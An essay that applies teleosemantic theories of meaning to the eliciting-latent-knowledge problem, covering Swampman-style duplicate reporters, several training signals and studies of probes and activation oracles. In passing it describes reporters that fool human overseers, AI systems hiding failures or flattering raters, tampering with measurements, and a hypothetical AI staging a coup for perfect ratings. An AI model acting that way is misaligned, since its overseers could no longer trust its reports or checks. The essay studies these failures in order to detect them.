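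The post says that further training would remove many such accidents, and focuses more on interpretations that would survive it. If the predictor contains a model of human thinking, the reporter can assign "the diamond is in the room" to the part that represents what the teacher would conclude. It then reports that part faithfully, and says "yes" when the camera is fooled. A more elaborate reporter would work out the teacher's answer and then construct an interpretation of the network that makes it true. This is possible in principle, because Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The post concedes that a reporter that already has the teacher's answer seems to have no reason to construct such an interpretation, but suggests that training might find a way to construct interpretations without simulating the teacher first.

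We still need a way to say which interpretation is intended, and the post suggests that a term's history may help. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Teleosemantics extends this idea from names to representations in general, and it excludes some of the easily constructed interpretations. On Shea's theory, for example, an accidental match with the egg state can't give an answer its content, because the correlation must hold for a single underlying reason. A match with the teacher's conclusions is harder to exclude, because those conclusions explain why the labels are what they are.

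## Whether a duplicate reporter with no history means anything

If a reporter's meaning depends on its history, an identical reporter without that history might mean nothing. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a human version in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body as he stands nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which philosophers call Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson thought it couldn't recognise them, since it had never met them, and wouldn't mean anything by the sounds it made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he raised the case as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which was historical but not based on functions.

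### A lucky first draw

Before training starts, a computer fills a network with random weights, which could happen to match those of a trained direct translator exactly. For a reporter with a million 16-bit weights, if every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of this is 2^−16,000,000, or about 1 in 10^4,816,480. A network can also behave identically without matching bit for bit, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the answers. But a layer of 1,000 units has only about 10^2,568 orderings, so this hardly improves the odds.

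This network is a history-free duplicate only as long as nobody has chosen it for its answers. Suppose a much smaller reporter has 20 bits, and only one setting of them makes its answers match the labels. An engineer who keeps drawing random bits until they do will need about a million attempts on average. The final bits arose by chance, but the engineer kept them because of the answers they gave, so this reporter has a selection history, like a trait that began as a random mutation.

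Even the lucky million-weight network has some history. Engineers chose its layout, connected it to a trained predictor and wrote the program that prints "yes" for a certain output. Only its weights are accidental, and the predictor's states keep whatever content their own training gave them. A closer parallel to Swampman would be a computer with none of this history, created entirely by lightning, predictor included.

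### Copies, distillations, second runs and edits

Engineers routinely make duplicates that do have histories. They copy a file of weights, or *distil* a reporter by training a new network on the old one's answers. They may also run the training again and get the same behaviour, or edit the weights by hand. The table applies the three theories to these cases, which Millikan, Papineau and Shea do not discuss.

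| Origin of the reporter | Millikan | Papineau | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Functions, if people made the copy because of what the original did | Functions from the original's selection or the copier's purposes | A task from the original's success or the copier's intentions |
| Distillation | Functions from its own training and its makers' purposes | The same | A task from its own feedback or its makers' design |
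| Second training run | Functions from its own training and its makers' purposes | The same | A task from its own feedback or its makers' design |
| Editing by hand | The engineer's purpose gives the edit a function | The same | Design gives the edited network a task |
| Lucky first draw | The weights have no functions | The weights have no selection history | The weights serve no task until someone uses or trains the network |

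A copied file is the simplest case. Each bit has its value because the matching bit in the original had that value, and the original's values came from training. Shea's definition of learning refers to a system's own dispositions, so it is hard to count the original's training as the copy's. But his evolutionary condition also covers cultural transmission, which is closer to what happens when people pass on a file because it works.

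Distillation can give the new reporter a more informative history than the old one had. Suppose a direct translator was trained on error-free labels, so its history left open whether its answers were about the diamond or about human judgement. It now labels 1,000 new videos, ten of which contain a convincing fake, and correctly answers "no" to those ten. A student trained on these labels would get ten penalties if it simulated human viewers and none if it followed the diamond. So agreement with human viewers can't explain why training kept the student, although agreement with the old reporter still could. If the old reporter were a simulator, its labels for those ten videos would favour human judgement instead.

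A reporter trained in a second run gets its functions from that run, not the first, just as a bat's wings have functions even though birds evolved wings separately. In a hand-edited network, the engineer's purposes help determine the functions. Suppose an engineer sets the weight *b* in the two-weight reporter to zero so that it reads only the predictor's state for the diamond. The edit has the function of making the reporter follow the diamond. If a cosmic ray happened to make the same change, the reporter would give the same answers, but the change would have no function.

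### What makes an answer wrong

Shea argues for requiring some history by comparing two systems that arise by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so objects glance off the edge of its hand. If success is whatever a system reliably does, Misser succeeds by missing, and an occasional catch is a failure. If an accident then rewires Catcher to behave like Misser, by the same standard Catcher has started succeeding at something else rather than making mistakes. Shea concludes that reliable behaviour alone is not enough for a real difference between success and failure.

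The same problem arises for a reporter with no history. Suppose lightning creates a swamp computer that prints "no" whenever the diamond is there and "yes" whenever it is gone. We could say that the computer is always wrong, or that it is always right because its "no" means the diamond is there. It has no history that would favour either reading. A trained translator that began answering this way because of a damaged memory chip would be different, since its training would have set a standard that it now fails to meet.

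In 1984, three years before Davidson's paper, Millikan concluded that an accidental double would have no ideas, beliefs or intentions because its evolutionary history would be wrong, and she repeats this in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996). She added that the double's utterances would be subject to an extreme form of the indeterminacy of translation, W. V. Quine's thesis that incompatible translations can fit everything a speaker does. Incompatible translations fit the swamp computer's "no" in the same way.

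Millikan's later defence appeals to what she calls real kinds. Richmond (2025) explains in *What really lives in the swamp?* that the members of a real kind are alike for a reason, so what we learn about some of them also applies to the others for a reason. People are alike because they share an evolutionary history, whereas Swampman is like them only because a philosopher described him that way. Shea finds this defence incomplete because some generalisations about people do extend to Swampman. If he fell off a cliff, for example, he would accelerate just as a person does. On Shea's view, Millikan needs to explain why generalisations about content should be different.

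This objection is even stronger for software. Once we know that two networks have the same weights, we can predict all of the duplicate's answers from the trained network's without relying on luck. According to Shea, the difference is that past success explains why a trained system has a mechanism that now succeeds reliably. We can still explain how the duplicate's weights produce correct answers, but not why it has weights that do.

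### Papineau's imaginary desert

Papineau argues in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* that such cases are irrelevant because they are imaginary. He had previously argued that a good theory could overrule the intuition that Swampman has beliefs. He changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would then be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau thought it clearly would not.

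Papineau's new argument compares teleosemantics to the claim that water is H2O. A traveller dying of thirst would be glad to drink from a pool of an imaginary liquid that behaves just like water but isn't H2O. This doesn't cast doubt on chemistry, because the chemists' claim is about the liquid that fills rivers and glasses in the actual world. Similarly, Papineau's central claim is that states with a selection history play the roles of belief and desire in the actual world, and something else could play those roles in an imaginary one.

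Papineau therefore doesn't have to deny that Swampman has beliefs. That denial follows only if the word "belief", even when applied to imaginary cases, refers to the kind of state that plays the role of belief in the actual world. He regards this as a question about English, and thinks teleosemantics doesn't depend on the answer.

Papineau thinks a theory could dismiss a few real exceptions for the sake of simplicity, but that many real Swamppeople would refute his claim. Accidental million-weight reporters don't refute it, because nobody will ever meet one. A computer could easily produce the 20-bit reporter by chance, but something so simple doesn't play the role of a belief or a desire.

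Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that teleosemanticists can't dismiss the Swampman objection by calling him fictitious. Richmond agrees with teleosemanticists that Swampman can't serve as an example of a system with representations, but thinks he can still illustrate how scientific explanations work. Suppose a physics laboratory popped into existence in a universe with no conscious beings. Explanations in quantum mechanics would work just as well there, so "observation" in those explanations doesn't require consciousness. We can likewise imagine a reporter without its history and see which explanations still work. The explanation "It said 'no' because it read the predictor's state for the diamond" works equally well for the trained reporter and for a duplicate produced by a lucky first draw.

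This supports a complaint by the philosopher Rosa Cao, who notes that cognitive scientists posit representations without mentioning evolutionary history. They seem to want a concept that describes how a system works now, while the best-known naturalistic accounts describe how it came to be. Papineau replies that history is useful when our knowledge of a system is incomplete. If we know only that a machine is useful for spinning cotton, it helps to learn that someone designed it as a bicycle, because this explains its quirks. Likewise, knowing that a reporter learned from human labels gives us a reason to test it on convincing fakes. But a duplicate would have the same quirks without the history, so his argument makes history good evidence rather than a requirement for meaning.

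### A true equation in a cloud of gas

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski treats the question as a choice between two senses of optimisation. Something is *historically optimised* if an optimiser, such as natural selection or a person, shaped it. It is *structurally optimised* if the hypothesis that it serves some purpose predicts its features well, whatever its origin. The duplicate's weights are only structurally optimised. If that is enough for meaning, the duplicate's answers can mean something from the start.

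The drawback is that other accidents become meaningful too. The universe contains so much gas, moving through so many arrangements, that somewhere the particles will briefly spell out "1+1=2". Demski doubts that we can rule this out by pointing out that nobody predicts the behaviour of gas by expecting messages in it. We need to be able to consider things individually, and expecting a true message fits this particular patch of gas very well at that moment. The objection would also count against the lucky reporter, since random weights usually give useless answers. Demski finds both options reasonable, but this distinction alone doesn't justify attributing meaning to Swampman and not to the gas.

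James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, suggests a way to separate the gas from Swampman. On his view, a meaningful state needs a producer, the mechanism that creates it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it, and its meaning depends on the roles these mechanisms play now. The gas has no suitable producer, while Swampman has a complete system of producers and consumers. A duplicate reporter has a producer, but the consumer of its printed answers is less clear. Diacoumis admits that several consumers might fit if history doesn't pick one out. An owner who wants to keep the diamond and a contractor who only wants to satisfy a reviewer could both act on the same "yes" but would give it different contents.

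Demski also points out that Swampman's brain would soon begin to improve his thoughts as he looked around, while the gas would disperse at once. On this account, Swampman could quickly acquire historically optimised thoughts. A duplicate reporter with fixed weights would neither disperse nor improve.

### Functions without a past

Some theories of function don't refer to the past. In Bence Nanay's modal theory, as Shea describes it, a trait's functions are effects that *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A heart that lightning had just created could have the function of pumping blood, because pumping would keep its owner alive. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define a function as a stable contribution to the goals of organisms, such as survival. An artefact can have a function because it contributes to its users' goals.

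A reporter has no fitness, so Nanay's theory could apply to it only through the people who use it. Maley and Piccinini's theory is easier to apply. If an owner installs a duplicate translator that reliably helps her keep her diamond, it has the function of doing so. If content also depends on what a user needs, the duplicate's "yes" has world content. But if its only user were the contractor, the same reasoning would give the "yes" judgement content. These theories can give an accidental reporter a function, but they do little to settle which of the two contents its answer has.

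One of Shea's two objections to forward-looking theories is that almost any output would be beneficial in some circumstances. A false "yes" might save the owner's life by keeping her out of a vault that was about to collapse. A theory needs to specify which circumstances count, and Shea thinks actual history is the best way to do this. Nanay counts only possibilities close to the actual situation. That excludes the collapsing vault if it is far-fetched enough, but it doesn't exclude convincing fakes when a search procedure keeps finding plans that produce them.

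Shea's other objection is that future benefits can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. This is a good reason for scientists to prefer historical functions when explaining animals. The objection is weaker against someone who attributes a function to the duplicate, because on any theory the duplicate got its weights by luck.

### The printed word and the fuel gauge

If only the weights are accidental, the duplicate's printed "yes" can still have its public meaning, because an engineer copied the word from English when writing the program. With that meaning, the "yes" is false when the diamond is gone. The swamp computer's "yes" has no such connection to English and resembles the word only by coincidence. A reader could still come to believe from it that the diamond was safe, and that belief would be true or false even if the printed mark was neither.

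Such marks can be useful without meaning anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Fred Dretske's story of a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a replica of his old Tercel. The replica matches the original except that its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Dretske denies that the gauge is broken, since nobody designed it to do anything. If it did happen to move with the fuel, a driver could check it against a dipstick and then use it to plan journeys. The needle would carry information about the fuel, even though that wouldn't be its function.

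An owner can read a duplicate reporter in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, accidental duplicates of the trained translator and simulator would each be exactly as reliable as the original, given the same predictor.

The owner would still have to find out how reliable her duplicate was. If it gave wrong answers 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row would be about 5 per cent, so such a run would be fairly good evidence of a lower error rate. But that evidence would apply only to cases like those she tested, and tests without convincing fakes can't distinguish a translator from a simulator. She would do better to compare the duplicate's weights with those of a reporter that engineers had studied thoroughly. If they matched, she could rely on everything the engineers had learned about the original's behaviour.

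She should then also doubt that the match was an accident. Even if the prior chance that someone had secretly copied the file were only 1 in 10^24, copying would be overwhelmingly more likely than luck.

### How a duplicate could acquire a history

Shea accepts that an accidental system of the simple, unconscious kind he discusses has no content at first, but he thinks it soon acquires some. He imagines an earthquake in a workshop assembling a copy of his wheeled machine, which travels to a power source. Once the copy has recharged there, its past success helps to explain why it is still running and still goes to that spot. If a fault later sends it somewhere else, it has failed. Similarly, a macaque formed by accident that reaches for grapes will soon have eaten some and learned from it, while one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them will not.

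On this view, evolutionary history isn't necessary for content. Shea considers this easier to accept than standard teleosemantics, on which a creature with no evolutionary history would lack contents even after a lifetime of learning. He allows that a swamp human might have contentful thoughts from the beginning, because it would be conscious or because its thinking would be so much more complex.

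A reporter might not acquire content so soon, because engineers often stop changing a network's weights after training. A duplicate with fixed weights could answer questions for years without learning from any of them. Its survival might not give it content either. Shea's example of the machine suggests that recharging could be enough, but his formal definition counts contributions to persistence only for organisms.

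If engineers trained the duplicate, it would have little left to learn. Suppose it matches a two-weight reporter that has trained on perfect labels until *t* = 100, so that *a* and *b* are both 2.64. Another 100 units of training would raise each weight to 2.99. About 12 per cent of each weight would then be due to training and the rest to luck. Shea allows stabilisation to come in degrees, so the duplicate need not acquire a task at an exact moment.

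Training would explain more if it included weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight that decayed at a rate of 1 per cent per unit of time would halve in about 69 units if training on the labels did nothing to offset the decay. With perfect labels, both weights would instead settle at about 1.96. The duplicate would then keep its ability to answer only because its answers kept matching the labels.

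People could also give the duplicate functions without changing its weights. Shea holds that a system can get a task function by being co-opted for a purpose, so installing the duplicate to guard a diamond could give it one immediately. An owner might also try several reporters and keep the duplicate because it served her best, which resembles the differential retention in Garson's theory. On Millikan's theory, the duplicate would be like the first animal with a useful mutation. It would have no proper function from its own past, but later copies could have one if people made them because the first reporter had worked. As with copies of a trained reporter, what their answers meant would depend on what the first reporter had done that counted as working.

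## How other training signals change the verdict

On a historical theory, what a reporter's answers mean depends partly on what counted as success when people trained or chose it. In the basic ELK setup, success means agreeing with a person who has watched the video, but trainers could reward something else. The table lists the main alternatives and how each score can fail to reflect the actual state of the room.

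| Training signal | What the score depends on | How it can come apart from the state of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's labels | What the person who ran the actuators believes happened | The operator's plan had an effect nobody expected |
| AI-assisted labels | What a person concludes with the best available help | The plan exploits something that person still doesn't understand |
| Later checks | The reading of an instrument or inspector | The instrument is wrong, or someone has tampered with it |
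| Approval | Whether a person who reads the answer accepts it | The answer is convincing but false |
| Results of acting | A measured outcome after someone relies on the answer | The outcome was lucky, or the measurement was poor |
| Consistency | Whether the answers fit together | The answers are consistently about something else |
| Penalties | How the reporter computes its answers | The cost of an answer has no fixed link to its truth |
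| Reconstruction | Whether another network can recover the activations from a description | The predictor is wrong about the room |

### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could operate the SmartVault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose a human could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. The operator labels the case "no", so a reporter that simulates the observer is penalized.

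Agreement with someone who only watched the video can then no longer explain a low loss. But a reporter could still match the labels without reading the predictor's variable for the diamond, by working out what a very thorough human would conclude after checking all hundred flaws. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a reporter would miss the operator's tampering only where the predictor missed it too, and there a direct translator would also fail. The two reporters would differ if the system later found an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows, because only the translator would report it.

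Adding a third input to the two-weight reporter shows how strong this effect could be. Let *k* be +1 if the thorough human would say the diamond is there and −1 otherwise, and let its weight be *c*. In 1 per cent of the training cases the operator has fooled the viewer, so *d* = *k* = −*h*, and the label matches *d*. In the rest, all three inputs match the label. Because *d* and *k* never differ in training, their weights stay equal, and the viewer's weight changes at the rate

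*b*′ = 0.99·σ(−(2*a* + *b*)) − 0.01·σ(−(2*a* − *b*)).

In the long run, *b* settles near ½·ln 99, or 2.30. In the transistor attack, the diamond is gone but both humans would say it is there, so the logit is −*a* + *b* + *c*, which equals *b*. The reporter therefore answers "yes" with probability 0.91. Even if half the training cases were the operator's tricks, the probability would fall only to 0.5.

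If the reporter's task on Shea's theory is to match labels, training on the operator's labels would make its answers about what the operator believes instead of what a viewer would judge. Theories that already took the answers to be about the world, because of the English words or the owner's purposes, would give the same verdict as before. On those theories, the operator's labels mean fewer mistakes in the training history.

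AI assistants could improve the labels further by helping people to make discoveries and check complicated arguments. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and capable, but they worry that gradient descent may learn some things with much less computation than any process people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, might take far less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. If trainers can use only a little more computation than the predictor needed, the assisted labellers may never match what the predictor has learned.

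In a proposal called imitative generalisation, people would try to adopt whatever changes to their own picture of the world best predict the footage. But the best predictive model might contain no variable for diamonds. Christiano and colleagues think it would be at least as bad if the model kept the variable but changed its meaning, especially if nobody noticed. In that case, Millikan and Papineau might disagree about the labels. For Millikan, the labeller's word "diamond" could keep its public meaning, which would make many of the labels false. Papineau derives a sentence's meaning from the belief it expresses, which might now be a true belief about something else.

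*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes conditioning a language model on the quality of its evaluator. Trainers use a range of evaluators, from poor to good, and in use they ask for answers suited to an ideal one. In Millikan's terms, the model's relational function might be to produce an answer that an evaluator of the stated quality would accept, with the stated quality as the adaptor. An ideal evaluator would accept "the diamond is in the room" only if it was, so a model performing this function would give that answer only when it was true, even if the answer was strictly about the evaluator. But training includes no ideal evaluator. The model has to extrapolate from the evaluators used in training, and it might end up giving answers suited to one who is harder to fool than they were but still fallible.

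### Labels checked against the facts

Trainers might also open the vault afterwards and correct the label. In the two-weight example, let a fraction δ of the training cases be ones where the video misleads the viewer but the label gives the facts, so that *d* = −*h* and *y* = *d*. This is the earlier example of mistaken labels with *d* and *h* exchanged. Exchanging *a* and *b* in the equations as well gives

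*a*′ = (1 − δ)·σ(−(*a* + *b*)) + δ·σ(−(*a* − *b*)),

*b*′ = (1 − δ)·σ(−(*a* + *b*)) − δ·σ(−(*a* − *b*)),

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = 2δ·σ(−(*a* − *b*)).

The right-hand side is always positive, so the reporter shifts towards tracking the diamond from the first step. If δ is 1 per cent, the probability of "yes" in the fooled-camera case falls from 0.5 to 0.31 by *t* = 100 and to 0.05 by *t* = 1,000. A few factual labels therefore have as much effect as the same number of mistaken ones.

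Trainers would probably miss some of the fakes. If a fraction ε of the cases are fakes that also fool the labeller, the equation becomes

d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = 2δ·σ(−(*a* − *b*)) − 2ε·σ(*a* − *b*).

The two terms balance when *a* − *b* = ln(δ/ε), and the probability of "yes" in the fooled-camera case is then ε/(δ + ε). If the trainers catch three out of four fakes, this probability settles at 0.25. This small reporter can't distinguish the fakes that trainers will catch from the ones they will miss. A larger one might learn to, and answer "no" only where a check is likely.

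Real networks sometimes copy fewer of their labellers' mistakes than this model would suggest. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When they added a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it often performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. They could tell that GPT-4 had improved on its labels because they had the correct answers, but measured against the labels, the improvements were errors. So a network can generalise past a weak teacher's mistakes, but we have to choose a standard before calling its answers right or wrong.

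Even a "ground truth" label depends on a measurement, such as a weighing, a jeweller's test or a visual inspection, so the screening-off argument still applies. The measurement can also be wrong, and a clever enough system might tamper with it.

Using several instruments makes it harder to say that the answers are about any one of them. Suppose there are 30 fakes, of which ten fool only a scale, ten fool only a jeweller, and ten fool only a heat-conduction test. For each fake, the trainers choose one of the three tests at random and use its result as the label. A reporter that tracks whether a real diamond is present answers "no" to all 30 and can expect ten penalties, because the chosen test is fooled a third of the time on average. A reporter that predicts the scale can expect about 13, because it answers "yes" to ten fakes that the other two tests would catch. However, a reporter that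 could work out in advance which test the trainers would choose could avoid every penalty by predicting that test's result.

The state of the diamond is the single underlying reason three such different tests usually agree, so Shea's theory favours world content over content about scales. Even if the answers are about "whatever the chosen test will show", that need not exclude world content, just as one step in the causal chain from the antelope's gene need not exclude the others. The case for world content in a reporter trained on varied factual checks is therefore about as strong as the case that a frog's signal is about flies.

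### Approval and results

When trainers use approval as the reward, the human reads the answer before judging it, so the answer can change the judgement. A person who has watched a convincing video might approve of "yes", but might also approve of "no" if it came with a clear account of how the thief replaced the footage. An honest reporter could therefore be rewarded for an answer that fixed labels would mark wrong, but so could a persuasive one.

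Lang and colleagues studied the problem formally in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), for raters who see only part of what an AI system does. They showed that training on such feedback can favour systems that conceal their failures, for example by suppressing error messages from a software installation, or that waste effort making their successes visible. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues note that AI assistants tend to go along with users' misconceptions, and they think the likely cause is overreliance on human feedback.

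Training on human approval does less than training on factual labels to distinguish whether the reporter's answers are about the diamond or about what humans would judge. On Millikan's theory, though, approval can strengthen the case that the answers are about the diamond. A rater who approves of an answer because they believe it is a hearer in the ordinary sense, whereas a scorer that compares labels has no beliefs. If hearers' beliefs have the function of being true, an answer that persuades the rater of a falsehood fails the rater, who is its consumer, even though it earns the reward. On Papineau's schema, the verdict depends on whose goal counts. If the reporter's goal of winning approval counts, success requires only that the rater be convinced. Shea's example of a child who claps for a parent's smile suggests the same for a reporter whose task is to get approval.

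It would be odd, though, for "yes" to mean "you will approve of this answer". If the rater would accept either answer with a good enough explanation, "yes" and "no" would both be true. It would be less paradoxical if the answer were about what the rater would think of the diamond after reading the answer, but giving the answer would still help make it true.

If trainers reward the results of acting on a report, the reporter has the kind of history that Millikan and Papineau look for. Suppose an owner approves a plan whenever the reporter outputs "yes", and trainers reward the reporter if the owner still has her diamond afterwards. Past reports then worked because the diamond was there when the owner relied on them. On Shea's theory, the reporter's task could be to help her keep the diamond, and the correlation between "yes" and the diamond's presence would directly explain the reporter's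 success. All three theories support world content here, as long as the reward depends on the diamond itself and not on the owner's impression of it.

Even so, the best-rewarded answer is not always the most probably true. Suppose the owner gains 1 from approving a plan that keeps the diamond, loses 9 from approving one that doesn't, and gains nothing from rejecting a plan. If *p* is the probability that the diamond will stay, the expected reward for "yes" is

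*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. At *p* = 0.85 the reward favours "no", although "yes" would probably be true. This "no" works partly as a warning, like Millikan's signs that describe and instruct at once. Trainers who wanted a plain description would have to reward accuracy as well as profit.

Results also have to be measured, which gives a capable system a reason to interfere with the measurement. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI called Cakey, whose trainers score its cakes from 1 to 10 for deliciousness. When Cakey becomes intelligent enough, it stages a coup and forces people to give its cakes 10s forever. A reporter with influence over plans could similarly tamper with the instrument the trainers use to check whether the diamond is safe. So the reward that gives the strongest reason to attribute world content may also create the strongest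 incentive to tamper.

### Consistency without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), needs almost no labels. It looks for a direction in a model's activations that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. If a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, gives the statement probability *p* and the negation probability *n*, its loss is

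(*p* + *n* − 1)² + min(*p*, *n*)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. In tests on six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was about 4 per cent more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

This loss has no term for the diamond or for a human's judgement. A probe that followed the diamond would have zero loss, since it would give "the diamond is in the room" probability 1 and the negation 0 whenever the diamond was there. A probe that followed a viewer's verdict would also have zero loss, as would one that gave the wrong answer every time. Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers therefore need some labelled examples to decide which end of the direction stands for "true". They cite Roger's finding that some probes with random weights scored well after this step alone.

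On a historical theory, the search gives the probe at most the function of separating statements from their negations. Any further content has to come from the state the probe reads or from the people who choose and use the probe. If the probe happens to read a state that represents the diamond according to Shea's theory, then it reads something about the diamond, but not because of the consistency loss.

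Mallen and colleagues tested whether such probes follow the truth when a model's output does not. They built 12 datasets of true-or-false questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained probes on activations from the Alice prompts and tested them on activations from the Bob prompts.

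The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, closed 89 per cent of the AUROC gap from a probe trained on Bob's answers to one trained on correct answers. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it still closed 75 per cent. Probes worked best in the middle layers. A separate method, which flagged unusual activations without labelled examples of untruthful answers, detected Bob's untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

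The results are encouraging because the probes kept giving the right answer after the models had stopped doing so. But as Mallen and colleagues point out, training on Alice's prompts can be described as a search for either the correct answer or "what the model will output". The two always match in her prompts, much as the diamond and the viewer's verdict match in error-free ELK data. Bob's prompts showed which one the probes tracked, but not which one their answers had been about, because a probe that matched the model's output on Bob's prompts would have been equally successful at predicting that output. The AUROC only measures agreement with labels the experimenters had already chosen as the standard.

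### Penalties on the way an answer is computed

If the labels leave the choice between reporters open, trainers can add a penalty that depends on how a reporter works. Christiano and colleagues consider several, looking for a case in which each one fails:

| What trainers penalise | Why it might favour the translator | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator contains a whole model of human reasoning | A very large predictor may need an even more complicated translation |
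| Computation time | A translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions | Simulating the human may be easy enough on the training cases |
| Working with many predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator needs only its video | A simulator could memorise a simple predictor and refuse to work with others |
| Inconsistency across cases | Humans might notice tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical one | A reporter could learn to make its stories look consistent |

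"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalizing computation time as more promising than the earlier proposals, but leaves open whether a clever set of training cases could make translation reliably require less computation.

A penalty can select a reporter without altering a single label. In the two-weight example with perfect labels, *a* and *b* grow together. Now let trainers penalise the size of *b*, so that

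*a*′ = σ(−(*a* + *b*)),

*b*′ = σ(−(*a* + *b*)) − λ*b*,

where λ is a positive constant. As training continues, *a* keeps growing while *b* shrinks towards zero, and the reporter becomes ever more confident of "no" in the fooled-camera case. Every answer still gets exactly the label it had before. Trainers can do this only because they know which weight reads the diamond, which is what they don't know in a real network.

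The complexity penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so it gives no new standard of correctness. Brains use a lot of energy, and selection presumably favoured frogs that found food using less of it. That may help explain why their eyes respond to small dark shapes rather than test for nutrients, but nobody concludes that a frog's signal is about saving energy. The penalty likewise helps explain which mechanism a reporter uses, but something else makes its answers right or wrong.

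Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing reporters that wait for the predictor's final video, since the diamond's position should be available earlier in the computation. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, whereas the simulator must wait to learn whether a viewer will see the rip. But the penalty could also favor a bad reporter that saves time by saying "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will stay *or* the human will believe it has. This reporter would already say "yes" when the thief has disabled the camera but hasn't yet decided whether to steal anything.

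The rule contains the same "or" that caused problems for the crude causal theory, but a historical theory doesn't have to include it in the meaning of the answer. In error-free training, both sides of the "or" were true in the same cases, and the penalty favored the rule because it was fast. A benefit of this kind can explain why a mechanism persists without setting the truth condition of what it produces, as with Papineau's soldiers, who fight better if they believe they won't get hurt.

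Penalties can still affect content indirectly, at least for a theorist who assigns functions to circuits. If a penalty leads training to produce a translator instead of a simulator, that theorist could say the answers have world content instead of judgement content. On Millikan's theory, the answers' consumers would need the same thing from them in either case. The trainers' purpose in adding the penalty may matter too, but trainers who had the same purpose but forgot to add the penalty would have given the reporter the same function.

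### Putting activations into words

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA, a method for fine-tuning a language model to accept activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, with correct answers that came from the text that had produced the activations. Some questions were about a chatbot's hidden instructions, and others asked whether a statement was true or a review was positive. The oracle also had to predict words that came just before or after the activations.

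They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59 per cent to the earlier method's 52. The oracles had never trained on activations from models fine-tuned in this way.

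*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a problem with evaluating these systems, called text inversion. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text alone, which would make it closely resemble a human simulator. The secret-word test gives some protection. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, so a correct answer is good evidence that the oracle can get information an ordinary reader would lack. But the experimenters scored the answers against a word they had planted, so the test measures how accurate the answers are if "the secret word is gold" has its English meaning, and doesn't establish that it does.

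A model may be especially good at describing itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same workings. With only 0.8 per cent of the training data, they did about as well as a method that copied the explanations of the most similar examples. The evidence for such privileged access is mixed, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. But in another study, they predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

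Success in this research depends on facts about the model being explained. The reports of a reporter trained the same way might therefore mean that the predictor *represents* the diamond as being in the room. Such a report would be true even if the predictor were mistaken and the diamond were gone. This might satisfy ELK's evaluators, who only hoped to learn what the predictor knows, but it is neither world content nor judgement content.

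The same content is even more natural for a describer trained without answers from people. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together. One turns an activation into a passage of English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the passage. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. They first fine-tuned both networks on Claude's summaries of the text behind each activation, after which the reconstructions accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation between activations. Training the networks together, with a penalty on the describer for drifting too far from its initial style, raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

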